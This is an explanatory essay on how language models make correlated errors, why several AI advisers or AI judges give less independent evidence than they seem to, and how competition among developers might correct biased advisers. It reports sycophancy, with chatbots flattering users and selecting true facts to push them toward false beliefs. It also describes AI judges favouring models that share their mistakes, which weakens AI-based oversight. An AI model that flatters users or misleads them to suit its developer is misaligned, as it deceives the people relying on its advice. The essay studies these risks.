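| Same wrong answer, as measured | 60% | 42% |
| Pairs of models above the random rate | 97.5% | 100% |

Models can agree more often than random guessing would predict without being closely related. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that raw agreement depends on how tempting each question's wrong options are. If 80% of wrong answers go to one option and the other two get 10% each, unrelated models will match 66% of the time when both are wrong. The Helm figure therefore doesn't prove that the models resemble each other in any deeper way, though a user who consults two of them can still get the same wrong answer from both, whatever the reason.

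Two good models also agree often simply because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, designed a measure called CAPA that allows for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models would agree, given their accuracy, if their answers were independent. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would both be right on 64% of the questions and pick the same wrong answer on about 1%, so they would agree on 65%. If the two models actually agree on 75%, CAPA is about 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

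Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. CAPA was higher in the more accurate groups. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern, even after allowing for shared developers and designs. On the Hugging Face questions, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement by about seven percentage points, so choosing advisers from rival companies removes only a small part of the overlap.

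Those models are now old, but newer ones appear to overlap at least as much. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two AI answers was better and compared their choices with trusted labels. Their panels included GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, each from a different developer. The table gives results for 400 pairs of answers.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation between errors | Independent judges the panel is worth | Accuracy of majority vote |
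|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| All eleven | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, a second judge catches about 40% of the first one's mistakes, while an independent judge with the same error rate would catch 92%.

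On another 300 pairs, the same three models picked the safer or better answer 71% of the time on average, and their majority vote did so 68% of the time. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the vote clearly didn't help much. Adding the three Gemini models and the five small ones raised the majority's accuracy to 71%, though the same addition lowered it on the first test. Weaker advisers that make different mistakes seem to help only where the strong ones have no big advantage.

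Faulty labels could explain some of this. If 4% of the labels were wrong and every model answered those pairs correctly, all the models would be marked wrong together. At an overall error rate of 8%, that alone would produce a correlation of almost 0.5. Hossain and colleagues found little change when they randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels, but they tested small models that were wrong on more than a third of the pairs, and a few bad labels matter less when errors are that common. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also mentions flawed questions as a possible reason GPT-4.1 and Claude confidently gave some of the same wrong answers to hard science questions.

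In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 75% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 98% of the time. At least one of the 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a user without the answers can't tell which model is right.

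Business advice is closer to forecasting than to an exam. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, which had already recorded the outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concludes that the three behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

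That figure overstates the problem because Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. If three forecasters said 50% for a series of coin tosses, give or take independent slips of 20 percentage points, their errors would have a correlation of 0.86 even though they shared no mistake. The direction of the errors is better evidence of a shared mistake. All three models gave "yes" too high a probability, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so adding a second or third model would not have removed the bias.

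### Can one model check another's work?

A user might instead show one adviser's answer to another and ask for a critique. This can catch careless mistakes, but it works badly on mistakes both advisers make. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark the others, weaker models scored too high because their wrong answers counted as right whenever the marking model had made the same error. Better models lost marks where they were right and the marking model was wrong.

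Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model got 51% right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model got 41%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes to their own, including models from other developers, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy.

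Shared judgments also affect people who never chose an adviser. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked the applicants independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. With the models, around 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably a poor match for the job, so shared error doesn't account for the whole difference.

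### Why the errors coincide

Nobody has established how much each possible cause contributes. Overlapping training data is an obvious candidate, since the big developers all train on much of the public internet, where their models can pick up the same misconceptions. Spiro found that the models' errors varied across five subject areas much as human forecasters' errors did before ChatGPT appeared. That fits the idea that the models learned their biases from people, but five subject areas are too few to show it.

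Similar training methods may add to the overlap. After the first stage of training, developers tune a model to follow instructions and give answers that people like. Goel and colleagues compared a Falcon model with similar Llama and Mistral models. CAPA was between 0.02 and 0.04 before this tuning and about 0.16 after it, perhaps because the developers had used similar examples. A Falcon model with a different internal design was still more like the ordinary Falcon model than like Llama or Mistral, so training data probably matters more than design.

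Not all later training has this effect. Hossain and colleagues trained three small models with a common method that rewards good answers, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment was much smaller than a leading developer's training, so it mainly rules out the simplest version of the explanation.

Developers can also train a model on another model's answers. If two developers use answers from the same model, both of their models may inherit its mistakes. Goel and colleagues trained large models on answers from small ones. They then looked at test questions that the small model got right but the large model got wrong when trained on correct answers instead. The large models trained on the small models' answers got 42% of these questions right, compared with about 12% of the questions that both the small model and the large model trained on correct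 answers got wrong. Knowledge had passed from the small models to the large ones, and mistakes can presumably pass the same way.

In the Helm data, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. That suggests some common source, but Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

### How competition could correct biased advisers

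The best theoretical case for competition concerns advisers' motives. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) find that a user can do well even when every available adviser's goals differ from the user's, if the user's goals lie within the mix of the advisers' goals.

Suppose two drug companies each offer doctors an AI adviser. Both companies want patients to recover, but each also gains when doctors prescribe its drug instead of its rival's.

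| Doctor's choice | Benefit to the patient | Value to company A | Value to company B | Average of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 5 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Drug B | 6 | 3 | 9 | 6 |

Company A prefers drug A even though drug B is better for this patient. But the companies' biases cancel out, so the average of their values equals the patient's benefit. The general condition allows unequal weights:

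*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *c* = *u*, to within *ε*

Here *u* is the value of an outcome to the user, and each *U* is its value to one developer. The weights *w* add up to one, and none is negative. The constant *c* shifts the value of every outcome equally, and *ε* is the largest remaining gap across all possible outcomes.

In the simplest version of the game, each developer releases a model and can't change it afterwards. The user works out which model would give the best results over many decisions and consults only that one. The theorem shows that in any equilibrium, where no developer would gain by changing only its own model, the user does at most 2*ε* worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser.

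Suppose both companies' models always recommend drug A, and Company B gets 2. If Company B releases an honest model, the doctor switches to it and prescribes drug B, and the company gets 9, so the dishonest arrangement can't last. In general, if users are getting bad advice, an honest model would attract them and improve their results. The weighted average of the developers' values would rise too, so at least one developer would gain from releasing that model. The gap *ε* can distort this comparison both before and after the change, so the theorem allows a loss of 2*ε*.

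Collina and colleagues prove the same bound for a user who consults every model, provided that an aligned adviser could tell the user the best action and that the developers respond to one another. They illustrate the second condition with a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, when two thirds of defendants are guilty. If the prosecutor ignores the defence, he has no reason to reveal anything, because the judge would convict by default. The defence lawyer, ignoring the prosecutor, describes every innocent client and half of the guilty ones as innocent. The judge then gets two thirds of the verdicts right, as many as by convicting everybody without listening to either lawyer.

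The theorem also assumes that users choose a model by its results. That is realistic for businesses that can test models on past cases, but much less so for people who want personal advice. And the theorem compares the user's results with those of an aligned adviser with the same information as the others, who could also be wrong. An honest rating agency with no records of a housing slump would still have misjudged mortgage securities.

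The experiments mainly test whether the condition is plausible. Collina and colleagues gave one model 100 differently worded instructions to create the advisers, then compared them with a target set of moral judgments. The best weighted mix had about half the error of the best single adviser, and for film ratings the error fell by more than 70%. A simple average did poorly, and on films it was worse than the best single adviser. The researchers needed the right answers to find good weights, but the theorem only requires that such weights exist. The theorem also depends on the largest gap between the mix and the target, while these tests measured average error.

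They then worked out the equilibria of some small games with up to six advisers. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and often better. Adding a second adviser usually helped the user significantly. These calculations check the mathematics in simple cases but don't test whether real developers behave this way.

A follow-up paper, *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), considers many users with different goals. It finds that competition can serve all of them if developers can offer each user a different model. This requires that each developer's interests split into a separate part for each user, and that some mix of the developers' parts for a given user matches that user's goals. Even when these conditions hold, users can end up with no useful information if every developer must offer a single model to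 everybody. A developer that dislikes what some users would do with a fact may withhold it from everyone.

In survey data, mixes of AI models' opinions matched the opinions of most demographic groups fairly well, and the match improved as the researchers added models. Errors were about 40% larger under a stricter condition, which helps protect users who share one model. Personalisation also carries a danger outside the theory, because a developer that knows its users well knows what they like to hear.

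### When every adviser leans the same way

The drug companies' biases cancel because one company's gain is the other's loss, but flattery doesn't cancel, because AI models can all err in the same direction. In the *Science* study of sycophancy, all 11 models endorsed people's actions more often than humans did.

Suppose a manager is keen on a deal, and three developers all gain when users go ahead with their plans. Their advisers act as if the deal were worth $4 million, $8 million and $12 million more than it is. No weighted average of these biases is below $4 million. The constant *c* can't remove the bias, because it raises or lowers the value of buying and of not buying by the same amount. At best, it divides the $4 million error equally between the two options, which leaves *ε* at $2 million. The theorem then allows a loss of up to $4 million, the full bias of the least biased adviser.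 An adviser that leaned $4 million against the deal would restore the condition, but a developer has little commercial reason to build one.

Accurate facts don't solve this problem. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports simulated conversations between a perfectly rational user and a flattering chatbot. In one version, the chatbot could state only true facts, but it chose the ones that best supported whatever the user had just said. In each round it had two facts to choose from, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. An impartial chatbot would mention a misleading fact 40% of the time, while one supporting a false belief would have a misleading fact available 64% of the time.

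Chandra and colleagues simulated a chatbot that flattered its users. Users were less likely to become almost certain of something false when the chatbot was limited to true facts, or when they were warned that it might flatter them, but neither measure removed the danger, and nor did using both. The simulation included only one chatbot, but three flattering advisers with the same facts to draw on would tend to choose the same ones, and their agreement would then look like confirmation.

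### Three opinions on an acquisition

Suppose the manager can buy a company for $50 million and asks three AI advisers what it is worth. Each estimate is typically off by $10 million, and the errors have a correlation of 0.5. That is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for leading models, though nobody has measured it for acquisitions. All three advisers' estimates are also biased upwards by $4 million, which favours the deal. The manager buys if the chosen estimate is above the price. The table shows how often the manager buys when the company is worth $40 million and when it is worth $55 million.

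| Manager's habit | Buys the bad company | Buys the good company |
|---|---|---|
| Consults one adviser, chosen beforehand | 27% | 82% |
| Consults three and follows the most encouraging | 50% | 96% |
| Consults three and averages their estimates | 23% | 86% |
| Consults three and buys only if all are above $50 million | 9% | 64% |

Following the most encouraging of three advisers is worse than having only one. The highest of the three estimates is about $10 million too high on average. Of that, $4 million comes from the bias all three share, and $6 million comes from picking the highest estimate, as an issuer does when it publishes its highest rating.

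Averaging removes the $6 million but is only slightly better than using a single adviser. If the errors were independent, the manager would buy the bad company 15% of the time instead of 23%. Correcting for the lean by subtracting $4 million from the average would help more, cutting the figure to 11%, though the manager would also buy the good company less often, 73% of the time. To estimate the lean, the manager could test the advisers on past deals whose results they haven't seen.

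A manager who chooses the advisers beforehand and reads every answer can't ignore a discouraging estimate, which prevents the equivalent of ratings shopping. The company's board needs the same protection, because a board that sees only the most encouraging report is like an investor who sees only the ratings an issuer chose to publish. The board should ask for every answer and a record of every adviser the manager consulted.

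This habit doesn't prevent the AI equivalent of catering, in which agencies loosened their standards to keep clients. A developer decides how agreeable its model is before the manager asks anything, so there may be no discouraging answer to read. Requiring all three estimates to exceed the price offsets some of the models' favorable bias, but the manager then misses more than a third of the good deals.

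Using advisers from rival developers also doesn't correct false information that all of them rely on. The rating agencies all used loan files that could contain inflated house values. The three AI advisers would probably all work from the seller's accounts, and if the seller has recorded sales that never happened, all three will value the company too highly. They could review one another's reports and still miss the problem, because none of them has seen the real sales figures.
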